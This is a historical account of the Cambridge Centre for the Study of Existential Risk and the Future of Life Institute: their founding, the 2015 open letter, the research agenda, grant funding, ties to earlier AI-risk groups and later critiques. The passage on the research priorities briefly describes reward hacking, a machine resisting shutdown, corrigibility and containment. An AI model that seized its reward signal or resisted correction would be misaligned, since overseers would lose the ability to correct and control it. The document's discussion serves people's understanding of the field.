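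Partnership could also help a company's reputation. A firm whose founders attend a safety conference looks responsible, whatever it does next, and may find it easier to recruit talented people. Talk about how powerful AI will become can also draw more people into building it. Musk and Sutskever, who had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, helped found OpenAI in December 2015. OpenAI set out to build AGI safely and became one of the leaders in the race to build it.

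In July 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quoted Tallinn's short defence of FLI's approach. He compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket. The first challenge is acceleration, but once the rocket is gaining speed, its makers also have to think about steering. The comparison suited an audience of engineers, but it assumed that advanced AI would be built. It left out the remedy Tallinn had once considered more practical, which was to confine AI to narrow jobs.

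In 2015 the case for partnership with AI researchers was probably stronger. Hardly anybody was doing technical work on AI safety, and few people outside the field could have started. A campaign by physicists and philosophers would have been easy to ignore and might have made young computer scientists avoid the subject. But to get AI researchers' support, FLI asked very little of them, as the open letter shows.

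### The open letter

FLI published the letter within a week of the conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first signatories. CSER's three founders signed, as did the founders of DeepMind. The letter's full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

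Most of the letter is about the success of AI research. The signatories said that the research was progressing steadily, that its effect on society was likely to grow, and that the benefits could be huge. Until then the field had mostly developed techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and they recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and attached a longer document with examples of suitable research.

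FLI's open letter of January 2015 did not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Its strongest word for anything that might go wrong was "pitfalls". It did not call for laws, limits on research or a delay.

Tegmark and Russell had been much blunter nine months earlier, in their newspaper article with Hawking and Wilczek. The January letter repeats, almost unchanged, the article's sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence. But it omits the warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history, and instead includes a recommendation to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls".

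### The research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the research that the letter recommended. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI. Many people commented on drafts, including Hassabis, Horvitz, Selman and Muehlhauser.

The first half of the document covered current and near-term problems. It suggested that economists forecast which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and that lawyers work out who should be liable for accidents involving driverless cars. Even if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the deaths that remained. The document left open whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, but included the question of how anyone could define and enforce a ban.

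For computer scientists, Russell and colleagues divided the subject into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also do something unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
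- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Verifying an AI system does not guarantee its validity. A proof about the system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will, if it can empty its own container, dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, for ever. Its designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

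Bostrom's solar-system calculator had illustrated the same point, but few computer scientists would find the vacuum cleaner example absurd, and many had written a faulty specification themselves.

The second half applied the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because it should first prove that the new version will be safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine therefore cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor that reasons the same way is safe.

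Validity becomes harder to achieve because a powerful system working in many areas would need to account for nearly everything people care about, and nobody can write all that down. Even a body of law works only because judges and citizens interpret it flexibly. Russell and colleagues suggested studying systems that infer what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They also warned that a capable system that learns from rewards might take control of the reward signal instead of doing its job.

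Under security, they proposed research on "containers" for systems that might behave badly if released. Under control, they discussed the worry that a machine pursuing almost any task has reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot finish the task if somebody turns it off. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist attempts to correct or deactivate them.

This half of the document cited *Superintelligence* six times, along with six technical reports from MIRI. It therefore included much of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried about, in terms that computer scientists would recognise.

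Russell and colleagues said only that the probability of human-level AI was not negligible, not that it was near. Like Rees, they compared a modest investment in research to house insurance. As an example of how badly experts can misjudge such things, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The example is a little one-sided, because experts, including Good, have also promised too much, but it takes little more than reasonable doubt to justify a small research budget.

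"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, says as little about extinction as the letter does. Its clearest reference to a danger to humanity is a quotation from the plan for a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, which raised the possibility that superintelligent systems might "threaten humanity". The paper also quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but omits the panel's equal doubt about a large-scale loss of control, the danger that this part of the research agenda was meant to address.

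### What a signature meant

People who signed the letter agreed that research on robust and beneficial AI was important and timely, but they did not necessarily fear extinction. Someone who worried only about driverless cars, or who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense, could honestly sign it.

The list of signatories supports this reading. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who publicly rejected the idea that AI would exterminate people. Signing was consistent with Etzioni's earlier work. In a 1994 paper that Russell and colleagues cited, he and Daniel Weld had argued that society would reject autonomous software unless somebody found a credible way to make it safe. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio also signed, which gave the letter the support of deep learning researchers, few of whom had attended the conference.

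FLI was open about its concerns. At the time it described itself as an organisation "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", a phrase that The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quoted that week. So reporters read the letter in that light, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described it as a letter about AI "developing beyond human control". The signatories had agreed to something much milder than the headlines suggested.

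The number of signatures grew quickly. CIO reported more than 1,000, and there were nearly 7,000 by the time AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI's website eventually showed 11,251. The early names are more informative than the total, because most later signatories were not leaders in the field.

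Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich all signed FLI's open letter. The 2009 AAAI panel had already favoured research on checking complex systems, so its chairs could sign without having changed their minds about the danger. But they had clearly become more willing to associate publicly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### Musk's gift and the competition for grants

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). FLI later said that the researchers' agreement had moved him to give the money. He was already concerned about the danger, having compared AI with nuclear weapons the previous August and spoken in Puerto Rico, but the letter showed him that there were respectable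 people to fund.

FLI could now run a grant competition like FQXi's, with the research priorities as a guide for applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how the competition worked. FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the first round and offered money for both projects and new research centres. Nearly 300 applicants responded (more than 300, according to FLI's annual report). Reviewers chose some of them to submit fuller proposals, and a panel made the final decisions in late June. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight, who would share about $7 million.

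The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it contributed. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the applications. Musk's terms required FLI to spend exactly $2 million in each of three years, so every one-year project left money in the later years that was hard to use. Open Philanthropy's grant solved this problem because it had no such restriction.

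Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but frank about the problems. FLI was still an all-volunteer organisation and had worked to a tight timetable. Some applicants could not tell what research was eligible, and others were unsure how to handle a rule that capped their university's overheads at 15 per cent of a grant. FLI also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants wondered whether so little money was worth the trouble, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The gap was unfortunate because the most capable AI systems of the following decade all used deep learning.

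There were also conflicts of interest. Dewey, who had helped write the research priorities, was heavily involved in running the competition while working at FHI, which led the bid that won the largest award. At least ten of the grants went to people who had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field, and FLI had held the conference partly to interest people in doing this research. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel's final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI-risk groups. But Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had its own social ties to several applicants.

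### Where the money went

The largest award, $1.5 million, was more than a fifth of the money. It was for a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which Oxford and Cambridge would run jointly, with Bostrom as principal investigator. This was the £1 million grant that CSER shared with FHI. Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* quotes Bostrom's plan to have computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts work together on the subject.

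The table lists some of the other awards. Most of the amounts come from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The figure for Heather Roff's study comes from the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, and the one for AI Impacts comes from Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015).

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Joint Oxford–Cambridge centre | $1,500,000 |
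| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of AI weapons | $136,000 |
| Anna Salamon, CFAR | Training in reasoning for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme in reasoning | $88,050 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Meeting on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI | $49,310 |

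The centre and the four grants for conferences and education left roughly $5 million for about 32 research projects, an average of nearly $160,000 each. Many of the projects lasted three years. Open Philanthropy was later surprised that some cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

Most of the projects were technical. Dietterich planned to build systems that detect when they face a situation their designers didn't anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices while allowing for procrastination and mistakes. Otherwise, a system that treated every choice as a true preference would infer that people wanted to procrastinate. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on AI systems that could explain their decisions. At MIRI, Benja Fallenstein studied simple models of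 machines that would not resist correction.

Open Philanthropy counted six projects on policy and strategy. The non-technical work included Peter Asaro's study of legal liability for autonomous systems and Michael Webb's research on the economy. A few grants paid for forecasting or planning. Seth Baum set out to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence, estimate how likely each step was, and calculate how much different precautions would help. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether safety researchers should work on near or distant problems. Most of the projects were technical, but policy's share of the money exceeded its share of the projects because of the Oxford–Cambridge centre.

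### What the first grants produced

A year and a half into the grants, Open Philanthropy reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Dewey, who had by then moved to Open Philanthropy, judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine others promising. He had not studied the projects in depth, and he had helped to run the grant competition.

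Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers would call their existing work AI safety without changing it. The breadth of FLI's agenda made this easy. Like the letter, which almost anyone could sign, the research priorities were broad enough to cover almost anyone who worked on reliable software.

The letter may have had more effect on public funders, whom CSER's founders had failed to win over in 2013. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, had seen the letter and contacted Russell partly because of it. Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him had more influence over public research agencies than it had expected.

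## How separate the institutes were from the earlier AI-risk community

Jaan Tallinn, a main funder of the earlier AI-risk community, co-founded both CSER and FLI. Even so, the two institutes are often said to have established concern about AI outside the rationalist and singularitarian circles where it had developed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* divides the field's history along these lines. It describes the earlier work as closely tied to transhumanism, with Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as key funders, and calls the years from 2013 to 2022, when CSER and FLI joined the field, a time of "separation from transhumanism".

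The older community was also changing its image. The Singularity Institute, the oldest AI-risk group, sold the "Singularity" brand to another organisation. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to its *Transparency and Financials*. Some of the separation therefore came from this group dropping an awkward word from its name.

### People

Tallinn came to the subject through the older community. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* dates his first reading of a Yudkowsky essay to 2007, two years earlier than the usual account does. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings, put them in order and format them for his phone, and then spent most of a year reading them. The two met at a café in California in about 2009 and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying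 concepts", which he said was very rare.

CSER's other two founders had no such history. Rees had written *Our Final Century* without help from Yudkowsky's circle, and Price knew of the intelligence explosion but had not worked on it. Bostrom was the only one of CSER's first eight advisers who led one of the older AI-risk groups. But the centre's first manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from Bostrom's institute.

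The two new institutes shared several advisers, including Stephen Hawking and George Church. Tegmark led FLI while advising CSER, and Musk advised CSER and became FLI's largest early donor. These ties connected CSER and FLI mostly to each other and much less to MIRI.

### CFAR's part in FLI

FLI had closer ties to the rationalists than CSER did. In January 2017 CFAR published case studies to show how its reasoning workshops had affected work on existential risk, including one about FLI. Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. Krakovna had attended a forerunner of these workshops in the summer of 2011, and until then she had not thought much about AI safety. She moved to Boston that autumn, became heavily involved with the local rationalists, and in 2013 helped them start a group house called Citadel. Tallinn and Tegmark met her there, and in 2014 the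 house became the hub for FLI's volunteers.

The case study credits the rationalist community with helping to create FLI, and CFAR with strengthening that community. The first claim has better support. Krakovna guessed that without the rationalists FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and that the Puerto Rico conference might not have happened. She added that some founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk anyway. The evidence for CFAR's contribution is a guess by Jim Babcock, another resident of Citadel, that nobody would have set up the house in 2013 without CFAR. But Boston's rationalists had held monthly LessWrong meetings since 2010, before CFAR's workshops began.

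CFAR was an interested party, since it was trying to demonstrate its own influence and had received one of FLI's grants in 2015. It also relied on its own alumni's guesses about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check.

Tegmark said that CFAR "was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute" because meeting so many talented, idealistic people had made him confident that the founders could succeed. In *Life 3.0*, published the same year, he began the institute's story with his New Year's resolution for 2014 and his visit to MIRI. Aguirre, the only founder who was not a CFAR alumnus, remembered a few people, including himself and Tegmark, beginning to think about the long-term future.

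These accounts are compatible. CFAR acknowledged that Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre already knew one another and wanted to do more about existential risk. The Boston rationalists gave them a workforce and the idea that unpaid enthusiasts could run much of an organisation. Tegmark's scientific contacts came from his own career. His account in *Life 3.0* does not make FLI look more separate from the older community, since MIRI was at the centre of that community.

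### Money

In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, promised to match donations to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) called Evans a long-time donor and Tallinn a more recent one. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) reported that other donors had given the full amount by January 2011, so the appeal raised $250,000 for the institute's work that year. Neither announcement said how much each man gave.

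Popular Science gave the other figures for Tallinn's gifts in this table in 2018:

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | $5,000 | About 2009 |
| Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000, shared with Evans | 2010–2011 |
| Singularity Institute/MIRI, in all | More than $600,000 | By 2018 |
| FHI | More than $310,000 | By 2018 |
| CSER | Nearly $200,000 | 2012 |

The totals for MIRI and FHI include gifts made after 2015, so they overstate what Tallinn had given by the time the new institutes were running. MIRI's lifetime totals, which include matching funds, are even less useful for those years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credited him with $1,085,447 in a copy from 2024 and $1,631,447 by 2026. Still, he was clearly supporting MIRI, FHI and CSER at the same time, and he also helped pay for FLI's launch.

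These organizations had other donors in common. Fortune (2020) noted that Musk also gave money to FHI, and Matt Wage helped fund both CSER and FLI in 2014. Thiel's foundation gave MIRI $1.6 million, but the new institutes did not name him among their early donors.

FLI also gave money to the older groups. FHI led the bid that won $1.5 million in FLI's 2015 competition. That award and CFAR's grant together made up nearly a quarter of the round, though part of FHI's award was for CSER. MIRI also won a grant, which probably makes up most of the $250,252 it had recorded from FLI by 2024. Most of the money in the 2015 round went elsewhere, including to established computer scientists such as Tom Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who had never depended on MIRI or FHI.

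FLI had already been running for about ten months when Musk announced the gift that allowed it to make grants. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) mistakenly say that FLI "began with a $10 million donation" from Musk.

### Ideas

The founders took most of their argument about AI from the older community. In the Singularity Institute's 2010 appeal, Tallinn said that humans had become the dominant species through their intelligence, would "cede that crown to machines" this century, and would have only one chance to manage the change well. Two years later, Price explained CSER using a comparison with gorillas that rests on the same reasoning.

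CSER's researchers have written openly about this ancestry. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter in a book from one of CSER's research programmes, traces the idea of a dangerous superintelligence from Good to Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the word "singularity". Vinge considered the "physical extinction of the human race" a possible result.

Price's definition of existential risk left out the loss of humanity's potential, and FLI's open letter left out superintelligence. The argument that a very capable machine might be dangerous does not depend on transhumanism, since someone who wants people to stay as they are has just as much reason to avoid being killed by a machine.

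### Audience

The older community already drew large audiences. More than 600 people attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in 2010, about twice as many as came to CSER's first public lecture in 2014. Many LessWrong readers also followed the new institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised CSER's first research posts there, and two effective altruist groups co-hosted the Cambridge lecture.

CSER and FLI brought in people whom the Summit and LessWrong had rarely reached. Rees could make the case to readers of *Science*, and AAAI reprinted FLI's letter in its magazine for computer scientists. The leaders of AAAI's sceptical 2009 panel signed the letter and helped plan the conference that led to it. Their involvement was FLI's clearest break with the earlier period, though rationalist volunteers also helped organise the conference and, according to CFAR, MIRI's future director Nate Soares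 was heavily involved in MIRI's preparations for it.

### What the founders added

In 2010 the Singularity Institute said it had up to four resident researchers, who were working on AI, a literature review and a book about rationality. Its visiting fellows, who ranged from undergraduates to people with doctorates, stayed for two or three months. Price and Rees could offer researchers university posts lasting years, under senior academics such as Partha Dasgupta or William Sutherland. A supervisor who knows a subject can catch mistakes and help a young researcher publish.

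FLI, which had no university host, relied on its scientific advisers and on the AI researchers who helped plan the Puerto Rico conference. The vocabulary was also plainer, and people could understand what "robust" AI systems meant without having read Yudkowsky.

Unlike MIRI, CSER also studied dangers other than AI. FHI had already studied many kinds of catastrophe, but CSER recruited specialists in them.

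Tallinn told Popular Science in 2018 that the centre's subjects other than AI were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came because they were worried about something familiar, such as climate change, would stay to work on AI. If all the founders had thought this way, the wider programme would have been largely a means of recruitment.

But Dasgupta and Sutherland had worked on environmental problems for decades, and few of CSER's first researchers worked mainly on AI. Tallinn's remark explains why he was willing to pay for a broad centre, but it doesn't describe what most of its staff did.

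### Why the older groups wanted new institutes

In the 2010 appeal, Tallinn complained that he could find no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously as the Singularity Institute, so he would follow it "across 10 time zones". This was a little unfair to FHI, which had been in Oxford for five years and which he later called "the most interesting place in the universe", according to Popular Science. Still, the complaint suggests he wanted a serious European organisation nearly a year before he shared a taxi with Price.

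FHI had a practical reason to help, because CSER would be a partner in applying for academic grants. Muehlhauser, at MIRI, also helped but was more cautious about what the centre would achieve.

According to CFAR's case studies, MIRI decided in 2013 to concentrate on technical research, which left more room for other groups to speak to the public. Krakovna had given this division of labour as a reason for FLI to exist.

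Effective altruists also considered where money would do the most good. According to Beard and Torres, effective altruists look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that extra effort is likely to help. Human extinction seemed extremely neglected. Bostrom had pointed out that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Funding a new centre might therefore do more good than donating to a cause that already had plenty of supporters.

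Wage and the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Peter Singer argued in an essay that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all future generations, whose combined value far exceeds that of people alive today. This is close to Bostrom's concern with humanity's potential, so a donor could support CSER for reasons that Price had carefully left out of its definition.

### A second root or the same one?

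On one reading, CSER and FLI also had origins in science, separate from the AI-risk community. Rees belonged to the older tradition of scientists' warnings, and he would have worried about engineered diseases even if nobody had ever written about the Singularity. Price's interest in existential risk came from Tallinn, but he brought a philosopher's standards to it. Tegmark and Aguirre had already organised research on unfashionable questions through FQXi. These academics had their own reputations and reasons for joining.

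On the other reading, the founders promoted older ideas under more respected names. Tallinn learned the argument from Yudkowsky and brought it to Price, and the older community supplied CSER's first manager and some of FLI's volunteers. The founders openly wanted to make AI risk respectable, so they presumably wanted to keep the substance of the existing concern.

The case for a separate origin is stronger for CSER than for FLI, and within CSER it is stronger for the work on other dangers than for the argument about AI. FLI's founders were mostly scientists, but the organisation depended on volunteers from a community already convinced that AI could be catastrophic. The AI researchers who joined in 2015 made FLI's research programme more independent, because they could choose problems and judge answers without relying on MIRI or FHI.

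### The three "waves"

Beard and Torres's history partly supports both readings. They divide the modern field into three "waves", meaning sets of ideas and methods rather than organised groups.

The first wave of existential-risk research began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Researchers in this wave shared his transhumanist and utilitarian assumptions, so they worried about anything that might prevent a vast, technologically enhanced civilisation. The second wave came from effective altruism. Researchers in it did not have to be transhumanists, but they still tried to create as much value as possible and thought most of it lay in the future. Many of them chose to work on AI because the field was small and their work could do more good there, whether or not AI was the most likely cause of disaster.

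Researchers in the third wave pay more attention to how one failure leads to another. They draw on environmental science, disaster studies and public policy, and they need not share a single ethical theory. The main example is a 2018 paper by six people at CSER, including Rees, Sutherland and Ó hÉigeartaigh. For any catastrophe, they asked which vital system would fail, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to stop it. A famine in one region, for example, does not necessarily threaten humanity unless something spreads its effects.

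CSER does not fit neatly into this sequence. Beard and Torres put Rees among the "concerned scientists" who came before the first wave. They say effective altruists helped found CSER and FLI during the second wave, and they use CSER's research to illustrate the third. They acknowledge that many scholars have moved between waves and that no wave has replaced the one before.

Their claim about the founding is convincing for FLI, which had Wage's money and volunteers from effective altruist groups. It is weaker for CSER, which Price, Rees and Tallinn had agreed to start by 2012, two years before Wage's gift. For CSER, the claim holds only if Tallinn counts as an effective altruist at that date. Effective Altruism (2018), the movement's website, said he had been one "for many years".

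Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, orders events differently, treating the founding of CSER and other new centres as part of an expansion that led to the second wave, whose members shared fewer assumptions than those of the first. Beard adds that other scholars understand the history differently. Sorting ideas into waves is helpful, but it is not evidence of who prompted whom to act in 2012.

Beard and Torres observe that Bostrom and his colleagues in the first wave borrowed the early concerned scientists' method of examining one cause of disaster at a time and tracing its effects. CSER's founders did much the same when they listed AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

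Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer whose work Beard and Torres discuss, calls risks "sexy" if they strike suddenly, involve impressive technology and fall within a recognisable academic subject. Soil erosion and overfishing are "unsexy" because they build up slowly and no discipline quite covers them. Apart from climate change, all the risks on the founders' June 2012 list were "sexy". CSER's scientific origins did not at first give it a very different view of what to study from that of the earlier AI-risk community, although Sutherland's work on biodiversity and the later interest in connected systems brought it closer to Kuhlemann's concerns.

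Beard worked at CSER, and so had some reason to see its current research as a more mature stage of the field. But a geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist helped write the 2018 paper, which is good evidence that the centre became a place where people from outside the older community could change which questions were studied.

### The "techno-utopian" critique

Cremer and Kemp think the older ideas survived the field's growth. Kemp worked at CSER and Cremer at FHI, two of the institutions their criticism concerned.

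"Democratising Risk" calls the dominant way of thinking about existential risk the "techno-utopian approach" and says it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism favours a larger happy population. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is likely to have the best effects on the distant future. Together, the three beliefs imply that failing to reach an enormous, technologically advanced future would be one of the worst things that could happen.

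The usual definition of existential risk then covers some outcomes that many people would not call disasters. Cremer and Kemp give the example of a society that lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much technological progress, which Bostrom's definition puts in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree, and argue that a field concerned with everybody's survival should not depend on the values of a small minority.

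Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to support the claim that the approach is unrepresentative. In one, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In the other, a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who replied were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that these figures don't show whether the views are true. There was also no survey of what the general public thought of transhumanism.

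Cremer and Kemp count citations to show that the approach is dominant. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total, while a 2018 paper that proposed an alternative had 24. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because one of Bostrom's papers had a 16-year head start and people often cite a definition without accepting the ethics behind it. They also point out that nearly all the well-known books in the field, including *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, share much of the same vision.

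The critique fits some of the founders much better than others. *Life 3.0* makes Tegmark a reasonable target. Price's definition avoids the main objection, because under it a stable society without new technology would not count as a catastrophe. Dasgupta cared about future generations, but economists had studied what people owe their descendants long before anyone spoke of longtermism. Cremer and Kemp distinguish that older concern from the view they criticise.

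Cremer (2021) introduced the critique to effective altruists in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, and it drew many replies. Some earlier reviewers had told the pair that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it was not dominant. The pair reply in the paper that the term describes an "ideal type", a simplified model that real writers match to different degrees. Using an ideal type is legitimate, but the claim is hard to test unless someone specifies how closely writers must match it.

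One commenter complained that Cremer and Kemp often asserted their case without addressing obvious counterarguments. The main example was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had questioned whether this was more practical than banning the dangerous ones. The commenter also asked how the democratic decisions they recommended would take account of people not yet born. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had read a draft, thought it polemical and suggested a narrower paper.

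Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list unanswered questions, not refute the approach, and that nobody demanded such thorough answers from more orthodox work. That is a fair defence of the paper's breadth, but the paper also accuses the approach of recommending dangerous policies, and readers could reasonably expect to see the best case for those policies first.

Another commenter pointed out that Torres, who wrote the history of the three waves with Beard, was originally a co-author of this paper too. The two critiques are therefore less independent than they look, though each still has to be judged on its arguments.

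Cremer's most serious charge was that senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared that effective altruist funders would punish the authors' institutions. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Will MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, answered that he would be glad to fund serious criticism, and a commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy said that anyone who predicted retaliation did not speak for it. These assurances may well have been sincere, but they could not change the field's dependence on a few funders, which CSER's founders had tried and failed to avoid in 2013.

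## What the two institutes became, 2015–2026

By the end of 2026 CSER was teaching master's students at Cambridge, and FLI was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. CSER had stayed fairly close to its founders' plan for a university centre that studied many dangers, while FLI had moved much further from its beginnings. In 2014 FLI had asked the founders of DeepMind to help plan a conference. In 2025 it wanted governments to forbid the superintelligence that DeepMind and its rivals were trying to build.

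### A second centre at Cambridge

After the European Research Council turned down CSER's funding bid in 2013, the centre relied mainly on private money. Late in 2015 Cambridge announced a much larger grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most academic subjects. The grant funded the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in 2016 with partners including Imperial College London and Berkeley. CFI was CSER's first spin-off, and Price led it.

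The Cambridge group finally had a big grant from a funder with no connection to Tallinn or Musk. But the trust was paying for a broader and less frightening subject than the one CSER had offered the European council. CFI's researchers have studied how AI might affect democracy, whether people can understand an algorithm's decisions, and what kinds of intelligence exist. In 2019 they ran a competition in which AI programs took tests that scientists normally give to animals. A funder could support this work, just as a computer scientist could sign FLI's 2015 open letter, without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

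With CFI nearby, CSER had less need to concentrate on AI. The two centres share a programme on the dangers and governance of advanced AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first manager, directs it and leads projects with AI researchers in China, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

### From engineered viruses to volcanoes

By about 2020, CSER had four research areas: biological catastrophes, extreme risks to the global environment, AI, and general methods for managing dangerous technology. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* listed the centre's aims as understanding existential risk, reducing it, and building a community of people who work on it.

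The biological work followed the founders' plan most closely. In 2017 Bonnie Wintle, who had taken over the horizon-scanning project, led some 30 European and American experts in identifying 20 emerging issues in biological engineering. CSER's researchers published the list in a scientific journal and presented it to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention. The following year they took it to the scientific advisers of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Diplomats had a use for such a list, since policymakers and academics at a meeting CSER convened in 2017 had concluded that biology was advancing too fast for organisations like the convention to keep up.

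CSER's best-known early publication on AI, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), examined how criminals and hostile governments might exploit AI in the near term. CSER wrote it with partners from technology companies and security think-tanks. The AAAI panel of 2009 had named criminal use as one of the neglected problems that talk of catastrophe might draw attention away from, but at CSER the same people worked on both criminal use and catastrophic risks.

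Other projects went beyond what the founders had in mind. Price had left huge volcanic eruptions out of his definition of existential risk, but in 2022 a CSER researcher and a colleague argued in *Nature* that the world was badly unprepared for one. They put the chance of an eruption this century as large as Tambora's in 1815 at about one in six. Humanity survived Tambora, so the paper concerned a global disaster rather than extinction. That year, CSER's Luke Kemp and others argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change.

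CSER's researchers also published on subjects even further from existential risk, including the conservation of waterbirds, the environmental costs of high-yield farming and the way newspapers rank business schools. These are respectable subjects, and a centre that asks its staff to publish in the journals of their home disciplines will naturally produce such papers. But a donor who had given money to prevent human extinction could fairly ask how these papers helped.

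Nuclear war is now one of CSER's main subjects, though it was missing from the founders' list of June 2012 and the centre's list of April 2015. In May 2026 CSER launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons, described in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. The centre's director warned that a new arms race might be under way. With this focus, CSER has moved closer to the tradition of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rees had always represented.

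CSER also advises politicians. It helped set up a group of British members of parliament concerned with future generations. In a 2023 summary for a funder, CSER said that it had advised the UN Secretary-General, the World Health Organization, the OECD and the British, American and EU authorities during 2022. The subjects included pandemics, nuclear risks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and AI. The list shows that officials were willing to listen but not what they did differently afterwards, and CSER had an obvious reason to make it long.

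### Directors, donors and a master's degree

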